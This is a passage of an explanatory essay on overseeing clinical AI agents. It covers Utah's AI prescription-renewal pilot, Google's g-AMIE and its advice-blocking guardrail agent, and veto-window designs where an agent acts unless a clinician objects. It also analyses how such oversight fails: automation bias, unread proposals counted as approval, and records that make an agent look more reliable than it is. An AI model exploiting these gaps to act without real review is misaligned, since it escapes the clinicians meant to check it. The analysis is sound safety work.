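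The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50. If each doctor had treated both groups at the higher rate, about five more patients per doctor would have recovered. Because they withheld the drug, the doctors also missed the evidence that the label was wrong. In a second experiment, the doctors failed to notice that the drug had no effect.

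Only the label distinguished one patient from another, so it was reasonable to rely on it at first. The experiment also did not test labels from a human colleague, which doctors might have trusted just as much. It still suggests that Utah's 91% agreement rate could be too favourable if the reviewing physicians saw the agent's recommendation before deciding. The independent reviewers could test this by hiding the recommendation from some physicians.

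Showing no recommendation also carries a risk, because the deferral message Jabbour and colleagues tested made undertreatment more common than it was without AI.

Both displays also depend on the agent correctly classifying its uncertainty. If it classifies an unfamiliar patient as an ambiguous case, it will show a list of plausible options with confidence scores that mean little. Neither display is quite right when only a fact is missing, as when Utah's agent defers because a patient needs new laboratory work. The most useful message would then name the missing test and give the date of the last one.

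### Who sets the threshold and who is liable

When LaRocco and colleagues asked who should set the confidence threshold, no single party won majority support. Regulators, independent clinical boards and other bodies at that level together got 59.5%, and AI companies got 5.3%. In Utah, Doctronic proposed the safety protocol, and clinicians consulted by the state helped revise it. The agreement gives no values for the thresholds, so the company probably has most of the control over them. The new questions about bleeding are better in this respect because anyone can read the rule and object to it.

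To study views on liability, the researchers described four cases in which an AI prescribed a drug and the patient had a serious reaction. Respondents rated the responsibility of the developer, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient from 0 to 5. On average, they gave the organisations more responsibility than the individuals in all four cases. The gap was smallest when the agent had low confidence and deferred to a clinician, who agreed with its choice. Clinicians who agreed with the agent got slightly less responsibility (0.16 points) when it had been confident. Patients got the least in every case, even though they had consented to the use of AI.

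These ratings show what prescribers consider fair, and a court might disagree. Several respondents expected to be blamed whatever the agent did. Utah's licensing division will not discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the agent decided, if that clinician has no direct contact with the patient. This protects the clinician's licence, but an injured patient can still sue.

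Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the agent to a physician's standard, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Yet its public terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, most patients could have recovered only $200. In May, the policy office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals, and the state's slides list updated liability terms among the changes to the pilot.

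### Federal rules

Utah can suspend only its own rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, and in January 2026 it issued new guidance on which clinical decision support software qualifies. According to LaRocco and colleagues, the guidance distinguishes more clearly between regulated and unregulated software and treats autonomous agents as regulated. They add that the FDA has cleared no autonomous prescribing service.

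In January the agency declined to comment on Utah's pilot and said the matter was outside its purview. By July it had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That leaves a state office and the company's own physicians to do most of the checking.

A bill in Congress, H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let an authorised AI system qualify as a practitioner eligible to prescribe. Representative David Schweikert introduced it in January 2025, and LaRocco and colleagues still described it as a proposal in 2026. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

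### Whether easier access justifies the risk

The case for the pilot rests on how badly ordinary prescription renewal works. The policy office cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Patients with a doctor may not get a careful review either, because a covering clinician often works through a queue of renewal requests without looking closely at recent results. An agent that asks every patient about side effects may do better.

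Physicians reply that a renewal is also a chance to notice a new problem. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, said in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that patients mention a headache or a rash when they come in, and a clinician works out whether the drug caused it. A respondent to the prescriber survey worried that clinicians who never see the renewal requests would lose track of who is due for a check-up. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that human review becomes occasional as the pilot advances.

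The policy office concedes much of this. It compares the pilot with emergency departments and pharmacists, who also prescribe or dispense without full records, but acknowledges that they can examine or talk to the patient in person. It also accepts that past results matter most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot treats. The people who gain most from easier access often have no regular doctor, and the agent is least likely to have their records.

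The office considered a stricter rule that would have required either the patient's health record or a free telehealth appointment before any renewal. It rejected this partly because so many people lack a regular doctor. But those people could have taken the appointment, so only patients who refused it or could not manage it would have lost access. The office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book the appointment, and document why they decline.

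The lighter rule seems reasonable for an allergy tablet, since a wrong renewal does little harm. For a blood thinner, both a wrong renewal and a missed one can be fatal, so the free appointment would be worth providing, as long as the patient has enough tablets to last until then. No one yet knows whether the pilot improves access. In spring the office had only anecdotes about the benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for the later phases, when physicians would no longer check each renewal first.

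## An agent that prepares the case and withholds advice until a physician signs

In Utah's pilot, a deferred patient simply waits for a physician. Google's g-AMIE (the "g" stands for "guardrailed") defers every case but does much of the physician's work first. It is a version of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), Google's research system for medical conversations. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how g-AMIE interviews the patient and drafts a diagnosis and a plan, but withholds both from the patient until a physician approves them.

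The researchers call this arrangement asynchronous oversight, because the physician can review the interview later instead of attending it. The agent resolves no cases without a physician's approval.

### From interview to signature

The agent interviews the patient by text chat. It asks about symptoms and medical history until it has enough for a first list of possible diagnoses, then asks questions to help distinguish between them. Before finishing, it gives the patient a summary to correct or add to, and explains that a physician will review the conversation.

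Another part of the software then writes a SOAP note (subjective, objective, assessment, plan), a format that doctors already use, and drafts a message to the patient. The overseeing physician sees the note, the draft and the full transcript on one screen, and can edit everything except the transcript. The physician then either sends the message or asks the patient for another consultation.

### What the agent may not tell the patient

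Vedadi and colleagues define individualised medical advice as either a diagnosis specific to the patient, based on interpreting their symptoms, history or test results, or a management recommendation tailored to the patient's needs. The recommendation can be for a drug, a lifestyle change, a test or a referral. Under this definition, the agent could explain what an endoscopy is but could not tell a patient to have one.

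The interviewing agent has instructions to withhold advice, but worried patients ask for it, and a model trained to be helpful may give it. A separate guardrail agent therefore checks every reply before the patient sees it. If a reply contains advice, the guardrail agent rewrites it, making at most three attempts per turn.

To test the guardrail, three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 earlier consultations. They agreed on only 80%, so the boundary is unclear even to people. The researchers took the final labels from the two students who agreed most, and the guardrail matched these 96% of the time. At about 13 turns per consultation, the 4% mismatch means roughly one misjudged turn in every two consultations, although some of these errors would only block a harmless reply.

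### Sixty simulated patients

Actors played the patients in 60 written scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold advice, and they wrote their own notes and messages. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and 19 others graded the results.

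| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Share of the recommended steps in the plan | 38.5% | 34.1% | 32.9% |
| Messages approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

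Six g-AMIE interviews did not clearly pass, but the evaluator did not judge that the agent had "definitely" given advice in any of them. In one borderline case, the agent had suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. Evaluators judged that physicians had "definitely" given advice in 15% of their interviews. One physician told a pregnant patient with epilepsy that blood tests were on the way before the overseeing physician had seen the case. Only one evaluator judged each interview, which is a weakness given how often the students disagreed.

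Each scenario also came with ten "red flag" questions about signs of serious illness. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them, and the two groups of clinicians covered 40.0% and 51.7%. Vedadi and colleagues point out that a good clinician would not need to ask all ten, so a score below 100% is not necessarily a failure.

The results are weak evidence of how these clinicians perform in ordinary practice. They had no training in typed consultations or in withholding advice, and doctors usually learn to connect their questions to a diagnosis as they ask them. Gemini, the model g-AMIE runs on, also produced the figures for diagnoses and plans by comparing the notes with an answer key. Human graders preferred g-AMIE's diagnoses and plans too, but even its plans contained well under half of the recommended steps. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employs its authors.

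### What the physicians' edits achieved

The overseeing physicians saw a clinically significant reason to change g-AMIE's plan in half of the cases. Yet independent graders thought their edits improved the diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. This may be partly because good drafts have more room to get worse than to get better. The edits did improve the recommendations for follow-up, but in 26 cases the graders thought the physician had not edited the message appropriately.

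Physicians were better at removing false statements. g-AMIE's rate of invented or misremembered details was 12.5%, lower than that of either group of clinicians. In one case, g-AMIE left a patient's upper right abdominal pain out of its note, then treated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely because the note recorded no such pain. A physician who read only the note would have found this argument convincing, so the transcript has to accompany the note.

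Because the physicians did not know which drafts came from software, the study also cannot show how much automation bias would affect them in a clinic, where they would know.

### What a useful handover contains

A physician who was not at the interview needs to know what the agent found, what is still unknown, the options and how soon someone must act. g-AMIE's record covers the findings thoroughly. It describes the main complaint under headings such as onset, location and severity, then lists past illnesses, operations, medicines and allergies. The objective section contains measurements, examination findings and test results.

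If the interview produced nothing for a field, the agent enters "N/A", which shows the physician that something is missing but not why. The agent may never have asked, or the patient may not have known. For the man on the blood thinner, the physician would find it more helpful to read that a kidney test before six o'clock would settle the dose.

g-AMIE often left the objective section empty, although the actors could report measurements such as temperature and pulse if asked. It was the one section in which both groups of clinicians did better.

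The record ranks the possible diagnoses, gives reasons for each and lists next steps. Physicians often deleted the reasons to shorten the note. In interviews, they asked for bullet points instead of long paragraphs. They also wanted the record to include the setting, since the same symptoms may call for different steps in an emergency department and a clinic.

The record has no field for urgency. The instructions for the plan cover investigations, treatments, referrals and follow-ups, but not escalation to more urgent care. The omission may be serious, because g-AMIE and the clinicians seldom escalated a case unnecessarily but failed to escalate several that needed it. Physicians often had to add the escalation themselves. A better record would open with a deadline and the reason for it, followed by what the agent has already told the patient to do.

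### When a warning cannot wait

One published interview shows why urgency matters. The patient, a fictional 47-year-old woman, had burning stomach pain. When g-AMIE asked at the end whether it had missed anything, she said she had vomited twice and the vomit seemed to contain coffee grounds, a possible sign of bleeding in the stomach. g-AMIE replied that this could be significant and asked whether she had any other questions. It told her to expect instructions by email but did not tell her when to go to hospital.

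The overseeing physician later added that warning to the message, telling her to go to hospital if the vomiting returned before anyone had seen her, especially with blood or severe pain. The study did not measure how long a patient would wait for the message, but in a clinic with a backlog the warning could arrive hours too late.

The message also advised her to avoid spicy and greasy food, large meals and alcohol while she waited for test results. It did not advise her to avoid ibuprofen, although she had said she took it for headaches and it can make an ulcer bleed. The nurse practitioner or physician assistant who interviewed the same patient did include advice to avoid this class of painkiller in the plan.

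Read literally, the bar on advice would forbid g-AMIE from telling her to go to hospital, because that is a recommendation based on her own symptoms. The definition has no exception for emergencies, so the guardrail agent might delete the sentence she most needed. g-AMIE could perhaps say that anyone who vomits blood should go to an emergency department, which is general information. But a patient's safety should not depend on whether software applies this distinction during a conversation.

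A hospital could instead write the exception into the rule. Physicians would list the red-flag symptoms and approve a warning for each that the guardrail agent could not change. This patient might be told, "This can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach. Go to an emergency department now. Do not wait for our message." The agent would send the warning at once and alert a physician without placing the case in the ordinary queue.

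If the list is too broad, many people will go to hospital unnecessarily, and emergency departments are also often short of staff and beds. The hospital would need to record how many of the patients it warned turned out to need urgent care, and how many emergencies the list missed.

With this exception, the agent only gathers information and warns of emergencies in the interim. That may be enough for most people at home, but it would not be for the student with falling blood pressure, who needs fluids while she waits.

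### Oversight in a real clinic

The first study of AMIE with real patients used closer supervision. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version with 100 patients of a primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. The ban on giving advice did not apply, and AMIE named possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the clinician.

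A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen and had to interrupt if they had an immediate concern about harm to the patient or others, if the chat caused serious distress or might lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the same physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. The researchers paused recruitment after the first ten patients to check the transcripts.

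No supervising physician had to stop a chat, although with only 100 patients the true rate of stopped chats could still be as high as about 1 in 33. Supervisors stepped in with remarks to three patients. In one case the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, and in another the supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE would recognise an emergency and send the patient to hospital.

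AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who attended their appointments, and ranked it first for 55. Graders found no significant difference between AMIE's plans and the clinicians' in safety or appropriateness, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine the patient and read AMIE's transcript.

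Research staff emailed clinicians the transcript and summary, but in 16 of 60 completed surveys the clinician had not had a chance to read them before the visit. Clinicians found the material helpful in 75% of the other 44. Some disliked receiving it outside their usual preparation time, because they then had to review the same patient twice.

This arrangement takes more physician time than an ordinary visit, because one physician watches the chat and another clinician sees the patient. That is reasonable in a first safety study, but it can't relieve a shortage. Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, has less demanding supervision. According to Vedadi and colleagues, a general practitioner must rate each of its replies within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation. g-AMIE's design has no such deadline, but a deadline only works if enough physicians are on duty to meet it.

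A larger trial may follow. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, February 2026) announced that Google and the healthcare provider Included Health would compare conversational AI with standard practice in patients across the United States, subject to ethics approval. It did not specify whether physicians would watch the conversations live or review them afterwards.

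### Whether shorter reviews are enough

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation in an earlier study. If a consultation takes 20 minutes, a review takes 12, so a physician could review 40 cases in an eight-hour shift instead of holding 24 consultations. But physicians asked for a further consultation in 4 of the 60 g-AMIE cases. If each of these takes another 20 minutes, the physician could handle only 36 cases per shift. If 50 patients a day used the service, the backlog would grow by 14 a day, and a convenient chat service might well attract more patients than the clinic had before.

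The time saved in practice could also be smaller. Typing is slow, so a spoken visit may take less time than the text consultations in the comparison. Physicians who reviewed the cases described editing as mentally demanding, and g-AMIE's long notes took slightly more time to review than the clinicians' notes.

In the Boston study, Brodeur and colleagues found no association between AMIE's confidence and its diagnostic accuracy. Its confidence rose during the conversation whether or not its diagnosis was right. This is a reason for caution about letting an agent send its message without review when it is confident, because a threshold on AMIE's confidence would select cases for review little better than chance.

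A hospital could instead shorten the review. Since the edits seldom improved g-AMIE's diagnoses, physicians might spend less time rewriting the diagnoses and more on urgency, follow-up and any detail in the note that the transcript contradicts. If this cut a review to eight minutes, the physician could handle about 51 patients in a shift, just enough for the 50 who arrive. Nobody has tested whether physicians working at that speed would still notice the missing abdominal pain.

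## Treatment that proceeds unless a clinician objects

If no physician signs g-AMIE's message, the patient gets no advice. In the opposite design, an agent proposes a treatment and goes ahead unless a clinician objects within a fixed time (a veto window).

### Three routes for a proposed action

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at the company Altitude propose, in *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control*, that some decisions in chronic disease take effect unless a clinician objects. Their agent would try to bring conditions such as high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes under control as quickly as possible. It would propose clinical actions, such as changing a dose or ordering a test, and operational ones, such as booking a visit. A supervisory program would check each proposed action and send it down one of three routes.

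| Route | When it applies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | The action is operational and low-risk, the agent is confident, the patient resembles those in the training data, and the action respects consent and limits on contact | Booking a follow-up, sending a refill reminder |
| Act unless a clinician objects in time | The action is clinical and at or near the risk limit, or the agent is moderately confident | A standard dose increase that guidelines support |
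| Wait for a clinician, with no default | The risk is above the limit, confidence is low, the patient is unusual, or the decision is of a kind reserved for people | Starting a new drug, going against a patient's stated wishes |

Any one of the conditions in the last row makes the agent wait. The program checks whether a patient is unusual separately from how confident the agent is, because an agent can be confident and wrong about a kind of patient it has never seen, such as the student with the rare immune disorder. The last route might also catch the widow's case, because if both of her statements are on record, any decision about intensive care would contradict one of them.

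However, the conditions provide no route for a clinical action that is well below the risk limit and about which the agent is confident. Singh and colleagues presumably meant such actions to have a veto window too, but as written, the window covers riskier clinical actions and omits the safest ones, which are the best candidates for it.

Singh and colleagues do not specify how long the window should be. They expect the agent to decide more independently as it builds up a good record, but do not say when this would be safe. They tested how the agent learns, using simulated patients, but not the routing, which would have required a model of how clinicians respond.

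### An algorithm that prescribed subject to veto

The closest real test of this approach is a trial in stem-cell transplant patients that Junren Chen and colleagues published in 2025. After a transplant, the donor's immune cells can attack the patient's body, a complication called graft-versus-host disease, which can be fatal when severe. An algorithm called daGOAT predicted which patients were at risk of severe disease and prescribed ruxolitinib, a drug that suppresses the immune system, to prevent it. LaRocco and colleagues describe these prescriptions as "subject to physician veto" and know of no other published prospective trial of autonomous prescribing.

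According to Syfrah's *NCT05600855* (2022), a copy of the trial's registry entry, the trial aimed to enrol 115 patients at one hospital in Tianjin and ran from January 2023 to December 2024. High-risk patients were to get 5 mg of ruxolitinib twice a day and moderate-risk patients half as much, until at least 60 days after the transplant. Low-risk patients got only the usual preventive treatment.

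Chen and Gale (2026) report in *Physician-complementing artificial intelligence in haematology* that most physicians and patients let the algorithm prescribe, although they were free to change or decline its prescriptions. Their summary doesn't give the number of refusals or the rate of severe disease.

Acceptance is also weak evidence that the prescriptions were right. The algorithm tracked more than 140 changing measurements, and Chen and Gale argue that no physician can consciously weigh so many. They describe an earlier study in which specialists said they needed 15 facts to decide whether a transplant suited a patient with breast cancer, but based their recommendations on only three or four. A physician deciding whether to veto has the same limit. She can object if she has information the algorithm lacks, such as a fever that began this morning, but she can't easily check how it weighed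 everything else.

The main outcome was severe disease within 100 days of the transplant. The study had no control group, so its results can only be compared with those of patients treated at another time or place. A low rate of severe disease might be due to the drug, regardless of who chose the patients. *Efficacy and safety of ruxolitinib for graft-versus-host disease prophylaxis* pooled studies of the drug and found severe acute disease in 2.9% of patients who took it preventively (95% interval 0.6 to 5.2), based on evidence of fair quality.

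A randomised trial should give a better answer. Syfrah's *NCT07588945* (2026) is due to enrol 438 patients from June 2026, and the main results are expected after the end of 2027. The control group will get standard prevention without ruxolitinib, so the trial can show whether the drug helps when daGOAT chooses who gets it, but not whether physicians would have chosen equally well.

Neither trial seems designed to test what happens when a physician is too busy to answer. Accounts of the first describe a right to refuse, which differs from a rule that silence counts as approval. The physicians were also transplant specialists, and Chen and Gale caution that their forecasts come from well-resourced centres and may not hold elsewhere. Their later article, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Prescribe Cancer Drugs and Perform Other Tasks*, describes a more cautious arrangement, in which the software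 enters a prescription only after a physician confirms the decision.

### A blood-pressure drug and a 48-hour window

Suppose a 58-year-old woman takes a common blood-pressure drug, and her home readings have stayed near 150/95 for two months. The agent proposes doubling the dose and gives her clinician 48 hours to object.

High blood pressure does its damage over years, so the 48-hour wait hardly matters. But if the default is to wait for a clinician's approval and a busy clinician doesn't respond, the patient could go without the dose increase until her next appointment, perhaps eight weeks away. If the increase is wrong, the patient may feel dizzy. A clinician who notices can lower the dose, and the effect will wear off over some days, but this won't undo the injury if she has already fallen and broken a hip.

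Proceeding is better than waiting when

chance the increase is right × harm of further waiting > chance it is wrong × harm of a wrong increase.

Suppose the agent's proposals are right 95% of the time. Each week of delay in a needed increase does 1 unit of harm, and a wrong increase does 40, mostly because of rare falls. If the clinician would stay silent for eight more weeks, the expected harm is 7.6 units from waiting and 2 from proceeding, so the agent should proceed. If the clinician would answer a day late, the expected harm from waiting is only about 0.14, so the agent should wait. The expected harms are equal at a wait of just over two weeks.

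The right default depends on how long clinicians would otherwise take to respond. If most clinicians at a hospital answer within a week, a 48-hour window is too short for this drug, because treatment would often start just before a clinician would have reviewed the case. The hospital can use its own response times to check whether the window is too short.

Now suppose the drug is methotrexate, which she takes for rheumatoid arthritis. While she waits for a higher dose, she is in pain and her joints may get worse. But if her kidneys have started to fail, the higher dose could build up in her body, shut down her bone marrow and kill her. In the table, the harm from waiting stays the same, and the harm from a wrong increase rises to 1,000.

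| | Blood-pressure drug | Methotrexate |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of waiting eight more weeks | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Expected cost of proceeding | 2 | 50 |
| Wait at which the two are equal | 2 weeks | 1 year |
| Accuracy needed to proceed rather than wait eight weeks | 83% | 99.2% |

The default should therefore flip to waiting, even though the agent is just as likely to be right.

Reversibility also determines how useful a late review is. A clinician who opens the message about the blood-pressure drug on day five can still undo most of the drug's effects, but with methotrexate, it may be too late by then. When a hospital chooses a default or an interim action, it can ask whether the next person likely to look at the case could still correct a mistake.

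By this test, daGOAT's prescriptions fall in between. The trial's rules allowed physicians to halve or stop ruxolitinib if a patient's white blood cell count fell dangerously low, and to resume it once the count recovered. But an infection caught in the meantime could be fatal, and so could the disease the drug was meant to prevent.

Waiting can also do permanent harm. An hour without fluids may permanently injure the student with falling blood pressure, while a nurse can stop a drip at any time, so the agent should start fluids by default. Sometimes neither treating nor waiting is easy to undo. A drug that dissolves clots can save a stroke patient's brain if a clot caused the stroke, but can kill the patient if a bleed did. No default is good enough in that case, so the agent has to keep calling clinicians until one answers.

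Singh and colleagues do not include reversibility among their conditions. Their example of an action suited to a veto window is a standard step that guidelines support, and increasing a methotrexate dose can be such a step. Their risk limit could exclude the increase, but only if whoever sets the limit thinks of it.

### Whether silence counts as consent

A clinician who doesn't answer may have agreed, may still be thinking, or may never have opened the message. In the Boston study of AMIE, for example, some clinicians had no chance to read the AI's transcripts before seeing the patient.

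Suppose the agent proposes 100 dose increases a week, of which five are wrong, and a clinician rejects every wrong one she reads. In a quiet week she reads 90, and an average of 0.5 wrong increases go through. In a busy week she reads 30, and the average rises to 3.5. Although 70 treatments go unreviewed in the busy week, no backlog forms, because any proposal she hasn't rejected goes ahead after 48 hours. A manager who watches only the queue will therefore not see the shortage, as is also the case with a threshold that falls when clinicians are busy.

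The shortage could also make the agent more independent. Singh and colleagues want the agent to gain independence as its record improves. If the program counts unanswered proposals as accepted, the record will look best where clinicians have the least time to object. A hospital should leave unanswered proposals out of the record until someone has reviewed them.

*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which concerns diagnostic agents in sub-Saharan Africa, argues that human override is a basic safety requirement for all health systems, not only well-resourced ones. It proposes that buyers check whether a patient or clinician can stop an agent's output from taking effect without human review. A veto window formally passes this check, but a doctor who sees 80 patients a day may have no time to object. LaRocco and colleagues worry that clinicians will then have to answer for actions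 they could not meaningfully verify.

Waiting is also a default, and it harms people too. Doctors often leave treatment unchanged when it isn't working, a habit known as therapeutic inertia. Singh and colleagues estimate that in a typical chronic-care programme about half of patients make a meaningful improvement within a year, and only about a fifth reach full control. They also cite independent modelling by Havarti Risk, which assumes that only a quarter to a half of recommended actions are carried out, depending on the setting. Some of the rest are presumably sensible refusals, but when a clinician never opens the message, no clinician has made a decision about the patient, just as when a dose goes up automatically.

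This is a good argument for the blood-pressure drug, where a long wait does more harm than an occasional correctable mistake. But it justifies proceeding because the patient is likely to benefit, not because the clinician has agreed. The patient's record should state that no clinician reviewed the change.

Singh and colleagues go further and argue that leaving treatment unchanged must be wrong once a patient has stalled, meaning that she has not improved in the expected time. For blood pressure, they suggest counting a patient as stalled after eight weeks. The argument is too strong when applied to the dose. The woman in the example may have stalled because she often skips her tablets. Doubling the dose would then do little at first, and if she later started taking every tablet, her blood pressure could drop too far.

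Their own plan for stalled patients is better than this argument makes it seem. The agent would increase its calls, reminders and bookings without asking anyone, and send the drug decision to a clinician at a higher priority. A phone call could reveal the skipped tablets within the 48 hours, at almost no risk. So while the clinician is silent, a hospital should have the agent take these steps before it changes the dose.

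### Limits on acting after silence

A hospital could start the veto window only when a clinician opens the message. Opening it doesn't prove that she thought about it, but it does give her the chance to object. However, treatment would never proceed if nobody opened the message, so the patient with the busiest clinician would wait longest.

If the first clinician hasn't opened the message after a day, the agent could send it to someone else with the authority to decide. If each of them independently misses 30% of messages, both will miss only 9%. But two doctors on the same ward are likely to be busy at the same time, so a pharmacist with authority to adjust doses may be a better second contact than another doctor on the ward. If neither contact responds, the agent could book an appointment and keep the dose unchanged, unless the hospital has already decided that the change is safe enough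 to make without a clinician reading the message.

The patient should also hear about the proposed change before it happens and be able to stop it. She may be the only person who knows that she has been skipping tablets or feeling faint. In the daGOAT trial, both patients and physicians could decline, and *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* proposes giving both the right to ask for a review.

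Repeated steps need a stricter limit than single ones. If each of three monthly dose increases has a 95% chance of being right, and the chances are independent, all three will be right about 86% of the time. The errors may be linked, though, because a patient who skips her tablets will seem to need a higher dose every month. A hospital could allow one unreviewed increase per patient and then require a clinician to decide on the next.

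These limits should be fixed rules in the supervisory program. Singh and colleagues use fixed rules for consent and for how often the agent may contact a patient, since an agent rewarded for quick results might otherwise break them to get results sooner. The hospital also needs a limit across all patients. For example, if more than a tenth of a week's proposed changes take effect unread, the program could stop applying changes that no clinician has read and alert whoever is responsible for staffing. Patients would then have to wait again, but managers could see the queue.

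## One intensive-care bed and several patients

If an agent assigns the last intensive-care bed because no clinician objected, another patient goes without it, whereas a dose increased in the same way affects only one patient. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for when new patients need intensive care and every bed is taken. It helps the unit's coordinators decide which current patients could move to another ward, but does not make any assignments itself.

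For each patient in the unit, the tool predicts the remaining length of stay, the chance of death, and the chance of returning to intensive care after leaving. A neural network makes these predictions from vital signs, such as heart rate and oxygen saturation, and from facts such as whether the patient needs a ventilator or has an infection. The developers trained it on patient data from 2017 to 2024. An hour-by-hour chart shows the five measurements that most affected the predicted stay and whether each made it longer or shorter.

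The tool does not suggest which patient to move. Hummel and colleagues want clinicians to decide that, partly because an explanation can show how the tool made a prediction but not whether the prediction is right. The tool might predict a short stay for someone who is in fact very ill, and a clinician would have to notice the error. This reason is sensible, but the decision sometimes falls to assistant doctors with little experience of making it. They need the tool most and are least likely to catch its errors. The tool is still in development, and nobody has reported how it affects patients.

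Much of what decides whether a patient is discharged is also missing from the data. Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven intensive-care nurses and resident doctors in Bristol for *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*. One nurse described good numbers as only the first stage. Clinicians also look at the patient from the end of the bed, and a delirious patient may need constant attention that the chart does not show. They keep a patient longer if she has already returned from the ward three or four times. They also ask whether the ward has enough staff and whether specialists will be there at the weekend.

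The nurses and doctors in Bristol also said that patients often stay in intensive care because no suitable ward bed is free. A model trained on past stays would learn these delays along with the time patients needed to recover. If it predicts two more days, the patient may need two days to recover, or she may be well enough to leave now but resemble past patients who had to wait for a ward bed.

### How a full unit already changes decisions

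Clinicians ration beds with or without software. Stelfox, Hemmelgarn and colleagues (2012), in *Intensive Care Unit Bed Availability and Outcomes for Hospitalized Patients With Sudden Clinical Deterioration*, followed 3,494 ward patients in Calgary who suddenly got worse. When no intensive-care bed was free, they were 33% less likely (95% interval from 57% less likely to 5% more likely) to enter the unit within two hours than when more than two beds were free. They were also about 90% more likely to have their goals of care changed, for example from full treatment to comfort care. Deaths in hospital did not differ significantly.

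The change in goals is worrying because a patient's wishes should not depend on how many beds are free. On a night with no beds, a doctor may be more willing to believe the widow's daughter, who says she heard her mother say she had had enough. A hospital could check whether bed shortages affect these decisions by recording the number of free beds whenever someone changes a patient's goals of care.

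Crowding also affects when patients leave. Wagner, Gabler and colleagues (2013), in *Outcomes Among Patients Discharged From Busy Intensive Care Units*, studied about 200,000 patients at 155 American units. Patients left about six hours earlier when strain on the unit was very high than when it was very low. Their odds of returning to intensive care rose by about 1%, and deaths did not rise. Many patients can probably leave a few hours early without much harm.

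Some patients may not be able to leave intensive care early safely, even if the average patient can. In *An Econometric Analysis of Patient Flows in the Cardiac Intensive Care Unit*, KC and Terwiesch (2012) found that early discharge freed capacity when the patients were less severely ill. Sicker patients who left early came back more often, and their second stays used up some of the capacity gained.

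None of this shows how much an intensive-care bed helps a patient. Comparing patients who got a bed with patients who did not would be misleading, because doctors send the sickest patients to intensive care, and the sickest die more often wherever they are. *ICU Admission Control* (Kim, Chan, Olivares and Escobar, 2015) dealt with this problem in an analysis of more than 190,000 hospital stays at 15 hospitals. It used how full the unit was when each patient arrived, which affects her chance of getting a bed but should have little to do with how ill she is.

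To illustrate the method, suppose that of 1,000 emergency patients who arrive when beds are free, 120 go to intensive care and 50 die. Of 1,000 similar patients who arrive when the unit is nearly full, 80 go to intensive care and 54 die. The second group has 40 fewer admissions and 4 more deaths, so admitting those 40 patients would have prevented about one death for every ten admitted. This estimate covers only borderline patients, whom doctors admit only when beds are free, but those are the patients an allocation rule has to choose between.

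The method fails if crowding harms patients in some other way. If the ward nurses are also overstretched whenever the unit is full, that may have caused some of the four extra deaths, and the method will overstate the benefit of a bed.

Kim and colleagues used their estimates to simulate a unit with 21 beds. They calculated that choosing patients by the expected effect of intensive care on their length of hospital stay and readmissions could save about $1.9 million a year.

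### Survival chance and benefit

Suppose the unit has one free bed and two patients need it.

| | Survival with the bed | Survival without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Patient B | 50% | 25% | 25 points |

An agent that ranks patients by their chance of surviving in intensive care picks A. If it ranks them by benefit, meaning how much the bed raises their chance of survival, it picks B. Over 100 such pairs, giving the bed to A every time would leave 105 survivors on average (80 A's and 25 B's), and giving it to B would leave 110. The patient with the better prognosis often doesn't gain the most from the bed, because she may also do fairly well on the ward.

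The tool's mortality prediction doesn't measure how much a patient would benefit from the intensive-care bed. Estimating that benefit requires two probabilities of death, one with the bed and one without it. The tool gives only one, and hospital records show only what happened where the patient was treated. This is why natural experiments like the one Kim and colleagues used are valuable. A hospital that sorted its patients by predicted mortality would be ranking them by risk, and might mistake that for ranking them by need for the bed.

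Suppose the estimates are uncertain, and A would gain between 15 and 25 points and B between 10 and 40. The midpoints are still 20 and 25. If every value in each range is equally likely, B gains more than A in two cases out of three.

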